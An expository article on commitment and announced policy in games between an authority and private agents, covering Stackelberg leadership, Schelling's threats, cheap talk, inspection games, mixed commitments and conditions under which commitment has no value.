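# Commitment and Announced Policy in Games Between an Authority and Private Agents

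## Leaders, followers and what it means to commit

Governments, central banks, regulators and inspectors often announce what they will do before the people affected make their choices. A central bank states an inflation target before firms and unions settle wages. A finance ministry declares that it will not rescue any banks, and the banks then decide how much risk to take. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats such cases as one kind of problem. Whether the announcement changes anyone's behaviour depends largely on whether the authority can commit. A commitment is a choice, or a rule for choosing, that the authority cannot change after the others have acted.

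### The basic terms

A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that ranks the outcomes for that player, such as profit for a firm or some measure of citizens' welfare for a government. The authority sets policy and may be able to fix it before the private agents choose. The agents respond to the policy they observe or expect. When the authority moves first, it is the leader and the agents are the followers.

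A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose or are expected to choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In games where players move in order, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose a factory decides whether to obey a safety rule, and a regulator, having seen what the factory did, decides whether to close it. If the factory complies, the regulator gets 2 and the factory 1. If the factory violates the rule and the regulator tolerates it, the regulator gets 1 and the factory 2. Closure gives both of them 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the regulator plans to close any violator and the factory complies. The plan doesn't reduce the regulator's payoff, because the regulator never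 has to carry it out. But if the factory did violate the rule, the regulator would leave it open, since closing it would give the regulator 0 instead of 1.

The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every planned response would still be a best reply if the time came to carry it out. The only outcome that passes this test here is the one where the factory violates the rule and the regulator tolerates it. A regulator that wants compliance has to change the game, and commitment is one way to do that.

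### One market under two timings

Heinrich von Stackelberg set out the standard example of leadership, which comes from industrial economics, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934). Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. The leader produces x, the follower produces y, and the price is 1 − x − y, so the leader's profit is x(1 − x − y) and the follower's is y(1 − x − y).

For any x, the follower's best reply is y = (1 − x)/2. In the simultaneous game, which economists also call the Cournot game, the firms choose at the same time. The leader's best reply then has the same form, x = (1 − y)/2, and both conditions hold only at x = y = 1/3.

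In the leadership game (or Stackelberg game), the leader fixes x first and the follower sees it before responding. The leader can work out that the follower will produce (1 − x)/2, so the leader's profit will be x(1 − x)/2. This profit is largest at x = 1/2, and the follower then produces 1/4.

| | Simultaneous game | Leadership game |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Follower's output | 1/3 | 1/4 |
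| Price | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Leader's profit | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Follower's profit | 1/9 | 1/16 |

The leader's output of 1/2 is not a best reply to the follower's 1/4, because producing 3/8 would raise its profit from 8/64 to 9/64. If the leader were free to make that cut, the follower would anticipate it and produce 5/16 instead of 1/4. The leader would then prefer 11/32, and the adjustments would continue until both firms were back at 1/3. So the leader's gain depends on its being unable to revise its output when it would like to.

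A leader can commit without giving up all its freedom. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who can first commit only to a set of actions and later picks one action from that set, at the same moment as the follower acts. This becomes the leadership game if each available set contains a single action, and the simultaneous game if the only available set contains every action. Their reasoning, applied to the market above, shows that a floor on the leader's output is enough. Suppose the leader commits to produce at least 1/2. It would like to produce less, so it produces exactly 1/2, and the follower, knowing this, produces 1/4. The commitment only has to rule out the deviations that would tempt the leader. No arrangement of this kind can give the leader more than its payoff in the leadership game.

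### What "announcing a policy" can mean

In ordinary speech a government "announces a policy" in at least four situations, and they work differently.

The announcement may report a completed act. The leader in Stackelberg's market has already produced its output, so nobody has to trust it about the future. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to bring commitment into the theory of strategy, gives an example involving an authority in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Police carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase, so once an officer has written down the licence number, the driver's threats cannot change the decision. The officer therefore writes it down before speaking to the driver.

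Or the authority may bind itself to a rule that makes its later action depend on events. An example is a central bank that must raise interest rates by a stated amount whenever inflation passes a stated level. Bassetto (2005), in *Equilibrium and government commitment*, separates commitment to an action from commitment to a strategy of this sort, and objects to models that blur the two. A government might promise a fixed tax rate on savings together with a fixed level of spending. If households save nothing, there is no revenue and the government cannot keep both promises, however sincerely it made them. On Bassetto's account, a conditional rule counts as a commitment only if the authority could carry it out whatever the private agents did. (The rule may also fix probabilities, such as inspecting one site in ten at random, which makes it a mixed commitment.)

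Threats and promises commit a player to responses that it would later prefer not to carry out. In a passage of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that Bassetto quotes, Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction to what the other player does. Someone who says he will fight if attacked, when he would want to fight anyway, is only reporting his incentives. The regulator's threat to close the factory is different, because the regulator would prefer not to close it. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so Schelling argues that it can succeed even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, provided the target believes it. A promise, by contrast, has to be kept when it succeeds. An authority that offers immunity to offenders who come forward must then forgo punishing people it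 now knows to be guilty.

Schelling's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Simply saying that $16,000 is his limit would not persuade the seller, since both sides know it is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so $16,000 becomes his real limit. Schelling notes, however, that the seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, which only shifts the bargaining to the third party. He also considers sturdier devices, including a public pledge of reputation and an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. All of them fail if the other side does not see and understand them.

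The last possibility is cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding, unverifiable messages that may still affect the listener's beliefs. They call a message about intentions self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. In the duopoly, "I will produce 1/2" fails this test, because a follower who believed it would produce 1/4 and the leader would then prefer 3/8. Only "I will produce 1/3" passes, because a self-committing message must describe a Nash equilibrium, so cheap talk gives this leader no advantage.

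An announcement can do more when a game has several equilibria. A government that announces which side of the road to drive on hardly needs penalties to get most people to comply. Theorists disagree about how much announcements help in other such games. Suppose two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, meaning that a hunter who expects to be believed will want to follow through. But even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would like the other to believe it, because he catches more rabbits when the other is chasing stag. Robert Aumann concluded that the message is therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

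Authorities also talk about what they know, as when a central bank describes the state of the economy. If an authority has a limited incentive to exaggerate, private agents will not believe its precise messages but may believe vague ones. Farrell and Rabin take this result from work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In *Can the government talk cheap?*, Conlon calls Stein's model of Federal Reserve announcements perhaps the most prominent application of cheap talk.

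### Commitment by degrees

Most real announcements fall between cheap talk and an irrevocable act. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, represent this range with one number, the loss a government suffers if it departs from the rule it announced. If the loss is zero, the government has full discretion and does whatever is best at each moment, regardless of what it announced. If the loss is infinite, it never departs from the rule. Speeches, contracts, laws, constitutions and treaties lie in between, and the loss may be anything from a policymaker's embarrassment to the political damage from breaking a statute.

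The duopoly shows how large such a cost must be. Suppose the leader announces an output of 1/2 and will pay a penalty if it produces anything else, and that the two firms then choose their outputs at the same time. If the follower trusts the announcement and produces 1/4, the leader gains 1/64 by breaking its word, so any larger penalty holds it to 1/2. But if the follower expects the leader to renege and produces 1/3, the leader earns only 1/12 by keeping its promise, against 1/9 before the penalty if it drops to 1/3, so its gain from reneging rises to 1/36. Penalties between 1/64 and 1/36 therefore allow two equilibria, one in which the follower trusts the leader and the leader keeps its word, and another in which the follower expects it to renege and it does. Only a penalty above 1/36 rules out the second.

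### One authority, many small agents

In the duopoly, the follower is large enough that its output matters to the leader. Most public policy addresses thousands or millions of people, none of whom matters individually. *Sustainable Plans* (Chari and Kehoe, 1990) models this as one government facing a continuum of consumers, each with zero weight in the population. No consumer expects the tax rate to change because they save a little more, so each takes present and future policy as given. The government, however, considers how its policy affects all of them. Policy and behaviour in the model can therefore depend on a record of past policy that omits individual consumers' decisions.

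Policy nevertheless depends on what the agents do together, so their expectations can affect it. Barthélemy and Mengus use bank rescues as an example. One reckless bank does not change the government's decision. If all the banks expect a rescue and take large risks, a rescue may become the government's least bad option, and the expectation proves correct. If they all expect no rescue, they act prudently and none is needed. The no-bailout clause in the European Union's treaty (Article 125) is meant to steer expectations toward the prudent outcome, but as Barthélemy and Mengus note, it did not completely rule out bailouts in the euro area.

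An authority in this position can find threats hard to use. In both Bassetto's model and that of Barthélemy and Mengus, the government responds only to the total or average of private choices. A threat of the form "if you all do this, I will do that" gives an individual no reason to behave differently unless the response changes what is best for that individual. An inspector who can fine one firm at a time has an easier task. The government needs a rule under which each agent would do better by acting differently from the others whenever they are heading for the bad outcome.

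Bassetto shows that such a rule exists in some cases but not in others. Suppose the government funds its spending with a tax on savings, and that this spending has no effect on how much people want to save. The government can fix the tax rate and let spending adjust to whatever revenue comes in. Each household then wants to save the same amount whatever the others do, and only the good equilibrium remains. Now suppose the spending pays for police who protect property, and that savings are worthless without them. If nobody saves, there is no revenue and there are no police, so no household has a reason to start saving. This equilibrium survives however firmly the government commits.

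Barthélemy and Mengus are more optimistic about bailouts. In their static model, the government can commit to a rescue slightly less generous than the one it would prefer once banks are in trouble. This makes it unprofitable for each bank to take risks in the hope of a rescue. The government gives up little by keeping its commitment, so even a tiny loss from reneging is enough to make it do so. The result depends on choices that can vary smoothly, so it generally fails where banks or governments face all-or-nothing decisions. It may also fail when the game repeats or information is imperfect.

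### The value of commitment

The value of commitment is the leader's equilibrium payoff with commitment minus its equilibrium payoff without it. In the duopoly it is 1/8 − 1/9, or 1/72. The regulator gets 2 if it can bind itself to close violators and 1 if it cannot, so the value is 1. This measure leaves out the follower's payoff, which commitment lowers in both examples but can also raise. In Chari and Kehoe's model, the government wants what its consumers want, and they are better off when it can bind itself to a moderate tax on capital. Without that power, it would tax capital heavily once people had saved. This is a case of time inconsistency, in which the policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out.

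Commitment has value only if the agents' choices respond to the policy. If an earlier contract obliged the follower to produce 1/3 regardless of the leader's output, the leader's best output would also be 1/3, and it would gain nothing by moving first. The agents must also be able to observe the policy or infer it. A follower who cannot see the leader's output will not produce 1/4 on trust, because it knows that the leader would respond to 1/4 by producing 3/8. Finally, the agents must believe that the authority will keep to the policy. If the leader is free to revise its output and the follower expects it to, the follower produces 1/3, and the leader's best output is then 1/3 too, whatever it announced.

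## What an authority gains by committing to an action or to a probability

The leader in Stackelberg's duopoly gains by committing to a single quantity, but an inspector gains less by committing to a single action. Visiting a site every time deters cheating, but the inspector must pay for every visit, and never visiting deters nobody. If the inspector can instead commit to a probability, such as visiting at random one time in ten, it may get the same deterrence for a tenth of the cost.

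### The inspection game

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) studies a game in which an inspector chooses whether to visit a firm, and the firm chooses whether to comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Inspection | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

The inspector loses 1 by visiting a compliant firm. It also loses when the firm cheats, but less if it catches the firm than if it doesn't. The firm gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 9 if caught.

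In the simultaneous game, no pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium. If the inspector stays away, the firm cheats. If the firm cheats, the inspector prefers to visit, since −6 is better than −10. But a firm that expects a visit complies, and an inspector who expects compliance stays away to save the cost of visiting. So in equilibrium the players have to randomise, and a player will randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff.

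If the inspector visits with probability p, cheating gives the firm (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, and complying gives it 0, so the firm is indifferent at p = 1/10. If the firm cheats with probability q, staying away gives the inspector −10q and visiting gives it −(1 − q) − 6q, or −1 − 5q, so the inspector is indifferent at q = 1/5. The only Nash equilibrium therefore has the inspector visiting one time in ten and the firm cheating one time in five, which gives the inspector −2 and the firm 0.

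Each player's equilibrium probability depends on the other player's payoffs, so a larger penalty for cheating does not change how often the firm cheats. If a firm that is caught gets −19 instead of −9, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 1/20, but the inspector still gets −2.

In the leadership game, the inspector binds itself to a probability p, and the firm learns p before it acts. If p is above 1/10, the firm complies and the inspector gets −p. If p is below 1/10, the firm cheats and the inspector gets −10(1 − p) − 6p, or −10 + 4p, which is worse than −9.6. The inspector therefore chooses 1/10, the lowest rate at which the firm still complies. The firm now always complies, and the inspector's payoff rises from −2 to −1/10, so the value of commitment is 1.9. The firm still gets 0. The heavier penalty also becomes useful, because with it an inspection rate of 1/20 would secure full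 compliance and halve the inspector's remaining loss.

The firm faces the same odds of a visit in both games, but it behaves differently because the inspector's reason for visiting differs. In the simultaneous game, the inspector is willing to visit only if the firm cheats often enough. If the firm were certain to comply, every visit would be a waste, so the inspector would stop visiting and the firm would want to cheat again. A cheating rate of 1/5 is just high enough to keep the inspector willing. A committed inspector visits one time in ten whether or not a visit is worth making at that moment, so the equilibrium can hold without any cheating.

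At an inspection rate of exactly 1/10, the firm does equally well by complying or cheating. It always complies in equilibrium because the inspector could commit to a slightly higher rate. At 11 per cent, for example, complying would be strictly better for the firm, and the inspector would get −0.11. If the firm cheated even occasionally at 1/10, the inspector would do better with a rate slightly above 1/10. But whichever such rate the inspector chose, a lower one still above 1/10 would be better, so the inspector would have no best commitment and there would be no equilibrium. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, therefore, the inspector chooses 1/10 and the firm always complies.

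The same pattern holds when the game lasts for many periods. In *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can count the visits and violates in at most one period. An inspector who can commit uses the same random schedule as one who cannot, but when the inspector can commit, the inspectee acts legally as long as any inspections remain, instead of violating with some probability. The preprint, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), credits the idea of "inspector leadership" to the mathematician Michael Maschler.

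Similar results hold for security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, reports a theorem by Korzhyk and colleagues that every best mixed commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender if guards who can protect a set of targets can also protect any part of that set. The defender can then use the same patrol schedule without knowing whether the attacker has studied it.

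### Committing to a dominated action

In the inspection game, commitment changes only the firm's behaviour. In other games, a leader that can commit may also do something it would never otherwise choose. In von Stengel and Zamir's quality game, for example, a provider chooses between high and low quality, and a customer chooses whether to buy. Conitzer uses the following payoffs for a game of this form, with the provider's listed first.

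| | Customer buys | Customer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality gives the provider 1 more than high quality whatever the customer does, so high quality is strictly dominated. In the simultaneous game, the customer foresees low quality and refuses to buy, and the provider gets 1. A provider that can commit to high quality makes the sale and gets 2. Conitzer points out that merely stating an intention to supply high quality wouldn't work, because the provider would gain 1 by going back on it.

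The provider does better still with a mixture. If it commits to high quality with probability h, the customer is willing to buy as long as h is at least 1/2. The provider's expected payoff is then 2h + 3(1 − h) = 3 − h, which over this range is largest at h = 1/2, where it equals 5/2. Guaranteed high quality gives the customer more reason to buy than necessary, so the provider can lower the average quality without losing the sale.

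Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixture from choosing at random which action to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the result of the draw before responding. The customer would buy when the draw gave high quality and refuse when it gave low quality, so a provider that drew with equal odds would average 3/2, less than it gets by always supplying high quality. The inspector would lose far more, because a firm that learned each morning whether a visit was coming would cheat on nine days in ten, and the inspector's average payoff would fall to −9.1.

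A mixed commitment helps only if the followers know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes two kinds of situation. In some, followers see the leader's action before they choose, so randomising doesn't help the leader. In others, they can observe how often the leader has taken each action over a long period, but not which action it is taking in their own case. Tax audits can work this way if taxpayers know roughly how many returns the office checks but not which ones.

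Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measure how much a leader gains by committing to a single action separately from how much it gains by committing to a probability for each action.

| | Inspection game | Quality game |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | −2 | 1 |
| Best single action | −1 | 2 |
| Best mixture | −1/10 | 5/2 |

In both games, committing to a single action beats the Nash equilibrium, and committing to a mixture does better still. In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, committing to a single action can do worse than the Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, consider games with finitely many actions and no exceptional ties. They show that if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply to it form a Nash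 equilibrium. So whenever the best commitment beats every Nash equilibrium, as it does in both games here, it must be a mixture.

In the quality game, the customer strictly prefers to buy when quality is certain to be high, so the provider can introduce a small chance of low quality without losing the sale. This raises the provider's payoff, because low quality is more profitable when the customer buys, so certain high quality is not the best commitment. The same reasoning applies to any single action that is not a best reply to the follower's response. It doesn't apply to Stackelberg's duopoly, because the follower there can choose any quantity and adjusts its output to every small change in the leader's.

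### Why leadership does at least as well

Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the pattern in these two examples holds whenever there are two players with finitely many actions each and the leader can commit to any mixture. The leader's possible payoffs in subgame perfect equilibria of the leadership game form an interval from L to H. L is at least as high as the leader's lowest Nash equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous game. H is at least as high as the leader's highest Nash equilibrium payoff in that game, and at least as high as anything the leader could get in a correlated equilibrium.

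Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions, one for each player, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player which action to take. This is a correlated equilibrium if each player, knowing only their own instruction, wants to follow it as long as the other player does too. Traffic lights at a crossing work roughly like this, since a driver with a green light can infer that the other road has a red one. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two actions are drawn independently.

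The argument for H starts with any correlated equilibrium and an instruction the follower might receive in it. From that instruction the follower can work out how likely the leader is to take each action, and the instructed action is a best reply to those probabilities. The leader's payoff in the equilibrium is an average across the follower's possible instructions, so under at least one of them the leader gets no less than that average. If the leader commits to the probabilities that go with that instruction, the instructed action is still a best reply. If the follower takes it, the leader gets at least as much as in the correlated equilibrium.

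Conitzer explains this another way. In a correlated equilibrium, both the leader and the follower must be willing to obey the mediator's instructions. If the leader can commit, only the follower must be willing, and removing a constraint from a maximisation problem cannot lower the maximum.

In the inspection game, an inspector who visits one time in ten averages −0.1 if the firm complies and −9.6 if it cheats. In the Nash equilibrium the firm complies four times in five, so the inspector averages −2. In the leadership game the firm always complies, so the inspector averages −0.1.

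The theorem allows the gain to be zero. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a condition under which it is positive, again for games without exceptional ties. If both players use all their actions with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium, the leader can do strictly better by committing, unless its equilibrium mixture is also the one that maximises its worst-case payoff. The inspector meets this condition, because its safest course would be to visit every time, which guarantees it −6. The leader's gain need not hurt the follower. The follower is indifferent between its actions in the Nash equilibrium, so it gets the same payoff if it takes the one the leader prefers.

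The lower end of the interval, L, needs a further argument, because an indifferent follower need not choose the reply that suits the leader. In most games the leader can change its mixture very slightly, as the inspector does when it moves from 10 to 11 per cent, so that the reply it prefers becomes the follower's only best reply. Since the change can be as small as the leader likes, the leader can secure a payoff as close to H as it likes, and so L equals H in these games.

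They differ only when the leader cannot break the follower's indifference in this way. Suppose a firm can file its accounts on either of two forms at the same cost, and the regulator gets 1 from the first form and 0 from the second. Nothing in the regulator's own conduct affects the firm's costs. Its payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, with or without commitment. (When there are three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold.)

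### Finding the best mixture

Trying out every mixture soon becomes impractical. A leader with ten actions who considers only whole percentages has more than four trillion mixtures to compare. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. For each action the follower might take, the method finds the mixture with the highest payoff for the leader among those to which that action is a best reply. The leader then chooses the best of these mixtures.

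Each of these questions is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers can solve linear programs quickly even when they have many variables. If an action is never a best reply, its program has no solution and the leader can ignore it.

The inspection game has two programs, one for each action of the firm. Let x be the probability of no inspection and y the probability of inspection, where both are at least zero and x + y = 1. The firm's condition in each row comes from comparing its payoffs from complying and cheating.

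| Reply the inspector wants | Inspector maximises | Firm's condition | Best y | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −y | 9y − x ≥ 0 | 1/10 | −1/10 |
| Cheat | −10x − 6y | x − 9y ≥ 0 | 1/10 | −9.6 |

The inspector chooses the first row. Conitzer contrasts this easy calculation with finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which computer scientists had no comparably fast method when he wrote.

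Many authorities can offer money as well as choose a policy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the leader commit to a mixture and also to payments that depend on the outcome, and the same method works with one extra variable for the expected payment. In one of their examples, the leader gets 0 in the only Nash equilibrium but 1/3 by committing to both a mixture and a payment. Committing to only one of the two would give it no more than 0.

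Payments wouldn't help the inspector, though. Cutting the inspection rate by one percentage point would save 0.01 but make cheating more attractive by 0.1. To offset that, the inspector would have to raise the firm's expected reward for complying by 0.1, ten times the saving.

### When the follower is indifferent

Both programs for the inspection game have the same solution, an inspection rate of 1/10. The firm is indifferent at that rate, and the inspector's payoff is −1/10 or −9.6 depending on what the firm does. In the quality game, the best mixture also leaves the customer indifferent, and the provider gets 5/2 if the customer buys and 1/2 if the customer refuses.

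Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In practice, a leader could instead adjust its commitment slightly so that the follower is no longer indifferent. A provider who commits to high quality 51 per cent of the time makes the customer strictly prefer to buy and gets 2.49, almost as much as 2.5.

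Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this kind of indifference is the normal case for mixed commitments. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best reply that would leave the leader worse off. They prove that for almost all payoffs, the leader has exactly one best commitment, which is either a single action and stable or a mixture and unstable. "Almost all" means that if every payoff in the game were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of an exception would be zero.

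Suppose the leader uses a mixture to which the follower has only one best reply. Small changes in the probabilities won't alter that reply, so the leader's payoff changes linearly with them. Unless that payoff is constant, the leader can gain by shifting the probabilities in one direction or the other. The best mixture must therefore lie where the follower is about to switch replies, so that two replies are equally good for the follower. Only by coincidence would both give the leader the same payoff. A single action would leave the follower indifferent only if two of the follower's payoffs were equal, which would also be a coincidence.

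The quality game is an instance of an example that Bulinski and colleagues work through. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise, so it is indifferent when the leader plays each action with probability one half. A best commitment at that point is stable only if the leader's two possible payoffs add up to the same total whichever action the follower takes. In the quality game, the total is 5 if the customer buys and 1 if the customer refuses, so the leader stands to lose half the difference, or 2, if the customer refuses.

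The possible loss is also rarely small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, there is only a small chance that the best commitment will be a mixture and that little will be at stake in the follower's choice. That chance falls in inverse proportion to the width of the range. Real policy problems aren't random draws, however, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often an authority's best commitment will be a mixture.

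This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's finding that L and H are equal in most games. The leader can still get as close to H as it likes, as long as the follower always chooses a best reply. But if the follower makes small mistakes, a leader that has adjusted its commitment only slightly has very little protection against them.

If the inspector visits 11 per cent of the time, the firm loses only 0.1 on average by cheating. A firm that values undetected cheating at 1.12 instead of 1 would therefore cheat, and the inspector would get −9.56 instead of −0.11. If the inspector visited 15 per cent of the time, the firm would have to value undetected cheating at nearly 1.6 before it cheated, and the extra visits would lower the inspector's payoff by only 0.04.

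*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this safety margin. It assumes that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of the best available, and that it chooses the one that is worst for the leader. This applies whether the follower misread the probabilities, the follower calculated badly, or the leader was wrong about what the follower wants. In the inspection game, if δ is 1/2, the inspector should visit 15 per cent of the time, and its payoff is −0.15.

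They also bound the leader's loss from such caution. The bound depends on how strongly the leader can influence the follower, measured by a number Δ. For every action the follower has, the leader can find a mixture that makes that action better for the follower than any alternative by at least Δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ of the range between its lowest and highest payoffs. To show this, they combine the original commitment with a mixture that strongly favours the desired reply. For the inspector, that means making a visit somewhat more likely.

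The limit can be far above the actual loss. In the inspection game Δ is 1, because cheating is better than complying by only 1 even if the inspector never visits. With δ at 1/2, the formula gives a limit of 5, but the actual loss is 0.05.

Adding a margin to the original commitment doesn't always give the best protection. Gan and colleagues construct a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the usual best commitment falls at least 1/4 short of what the leader could secure against an error-prone follower. The mixture that maximises the leader's worst-case payoff falls short by at least as much. Finding the commitment that gives the best protection is much harder than solving a few linear programs. They prove that even a close approximation is NP-hard to compute, so no fast method works for all games unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The difficulty comes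 from the number of actions open to the follower, and a computer can still find the exact answer when there are only a few.

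## When the power to commit is worth nothing or does harm

Against a single follower, a leader that can commit to any mixture of actions can expect at least what it would get without commitment, but sometimes no more. A leader can end up worse off than it would be without commitment if it can commit only to single actions, can bind only part of its choice, or faces several followers at once.

### Where commitment adds nothing

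Commitment is worthless if agents would act the same way under any policy. A duopoly leader, for example, gains nothing by committing to an output level if an earlier contract has already fixed the follower's output. Commitment is also worthless to an authority that doesn't care how agents respond. A weather service that wants only accurate forecasts gains nothing by binding itself to a forecasting method, even if farmers would change what they plant in response.

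The power to commit can also be worth nothing when the best commitment is already a best reply to the response it brings about. Suppose that low quality in the quality game gave the provider 1.5 instead of 3 when the customer buys. The provider's best commitment would then be high quality, which gives it 2. High quality would also be its best reply to a customer who buys, so the provider could get 2 in a Nash equilibrium without committing.

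This modified game has another equilibrium, in which the provider supplies low quality, the customer refuses to buy, and the provider gets 1. A provider in this equilibrium would gain 1 from commitment. Whether commitment has value can therefore depend on which equilibrium would occur without it. The results in the next two subsections compare commitment with the authority's best equilibrium without it, and by that standard commitment has no value in this game.

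### A test that needs only the commitment problem

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a condition under which commitment has no value. Checking it doesn't require solving the game without commitment. Let a be a policy, s a response by the agents, and v(a, s) the authority's payoff. Let C(a) be the set of responses that are possible under a, which will usually be the agents' best replies. Then define

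V(a) = the largest v(a, s) among the responses s in C(a).

Let V(a) be the authority's payoff from committing to policy a when indifferent agents do what it prefers, and let a₀ be a policy that maximizes V. Commitment has no value if some such a₀ is also the authority's best reply to a response by the agents that gives it V(a₀).

Hancart assumes that v is continuous, linear in s and concave in a. Concavity means that, against any given response, a blend of two policies does at least as well as the two do on average. The set of policies, the set of responses, and C(a) for each policy a are all closed and convex. Finally, if a response is possible at policies arbitrarily close to a, it is also possible at a.

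The condition is that the authority has "stable preferred strategies" at a₀, meaning that for every policy close enough to a₀, the agents still have a possible response that would give the authority V(a₀) if combined with a₀. A slight change of policy therefore doesn't rule out all the responses that made a₀ so good.

To find an equilibrium close to a₀, we take a small ball of policies around it. For each policy in the ball, we list the possible responses to it that would give the authority V(a₀) at a₀. The condition guarantees that this list is never empty. For each response on the list, we find the authority's best policies within the ball. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a policy a₁ and a response s₁ such that s₁ is a possible response to a₁ and no policy in the ball does better than a₁ against s₁.

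The authority gets exactly V(a₀) from this pair. No commitment yields more than V(a₀), and the authority can't get less because a₀ is also in the ball and would give it V(a₀) against s₁. A policy outside the ball can't do better against s₁ either. If one did, then by concavity a small enough step from a₀ towards it would stay inside the ball and also beat V(a₀) against s₁. The authority therefore can't gain by moving from a₁, and it gets its full commitment payoff without commitment.

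When each agent has finitely many actions, it is enough to check that V is continuous at a₀. Suppose the good responses disappeared at policies arbitrarily close to a₀. Because there are finitely many actions, the agents would have to choose the same inferior response along some sequence of policies approaching a₀. That response would also be a best reply at a₀, where it gives the authority strictly less than V(a₀). V would then fall below V(a₀) by a fixed amount at policies arbitrarily close to a₀, so it would not be continuous there.

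In the inspection game, V fails this test because it jumps from about −9.6 to −0.1 at an inspection rate of 1/10, where the firm stops cheating. The earlier calculation showed that commitment has value in this game, but the jump alone doesn't prove it, because Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary for commitment to have no value. If the inspector also needed practice, so that its payoff with a compliant firm was highest at a rate of exactly 1/10, V would still jump at that rate. But commitment would add nothing, because an inspector that expected compliance would choose that rate freely.

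Stackelberg's duopoly shows why the continuity test needs finitely many actions. In that game, V(x) = x(1 − x)/2 is continuous everywhere, but commitment is still worth 1/72. The leader gets its best payoff, at an output of 1/2, only if the follower produces exactly 1/4. Any small change in the leader's output changes the follower's reply, so the leader has no stable preferred strategies.

Hancart builds on a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, who showed that commitment has no value if the authority's best policy leaves it indifferent among all the agent's best replies. In such cases V is continuous at that policy. Many models in which agents submit evidence have this property, but one of Hancart's examples does not. We can recast it as a story about an agency that gives firms a small, medium or large quota. Four firms in ten are clean and the rest pollute. A polluter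 can hand over records that prove it pollutes, while a clean firm has nothing to hand over. All firms want larger quotas.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's payoff, clean firm | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Agency's payoff, polluter | 1 | −1/4 | −1 |
| Polluter's own payoff | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

Without commitment, the agency would give a small quota to any firm that proved it was a polluter. Polluters foresee this and withhold their records, so the agency does best by giving everyone a medium quota, for an average payoff of 1.45. Now suppose the agency can commit to giving a medium quota to any firm that confesses and holding a lottery for the others, with a 3/4 chance of a large quota and a 1/4 chance of a small one. Polluters have an expected payoff of 3/4 either way, so they are willing to confess. The agency still gets −1/4 from each polluter, but its average payoff from clean firms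 rises from 4 to 4.25, which raises the overall average to 1.55. If it made confession even slightly less attractive, every polluter would enter the lottery and the overall average would fall to about 1.4, so V has a jump at this policy.

### Committing to a way of reporting

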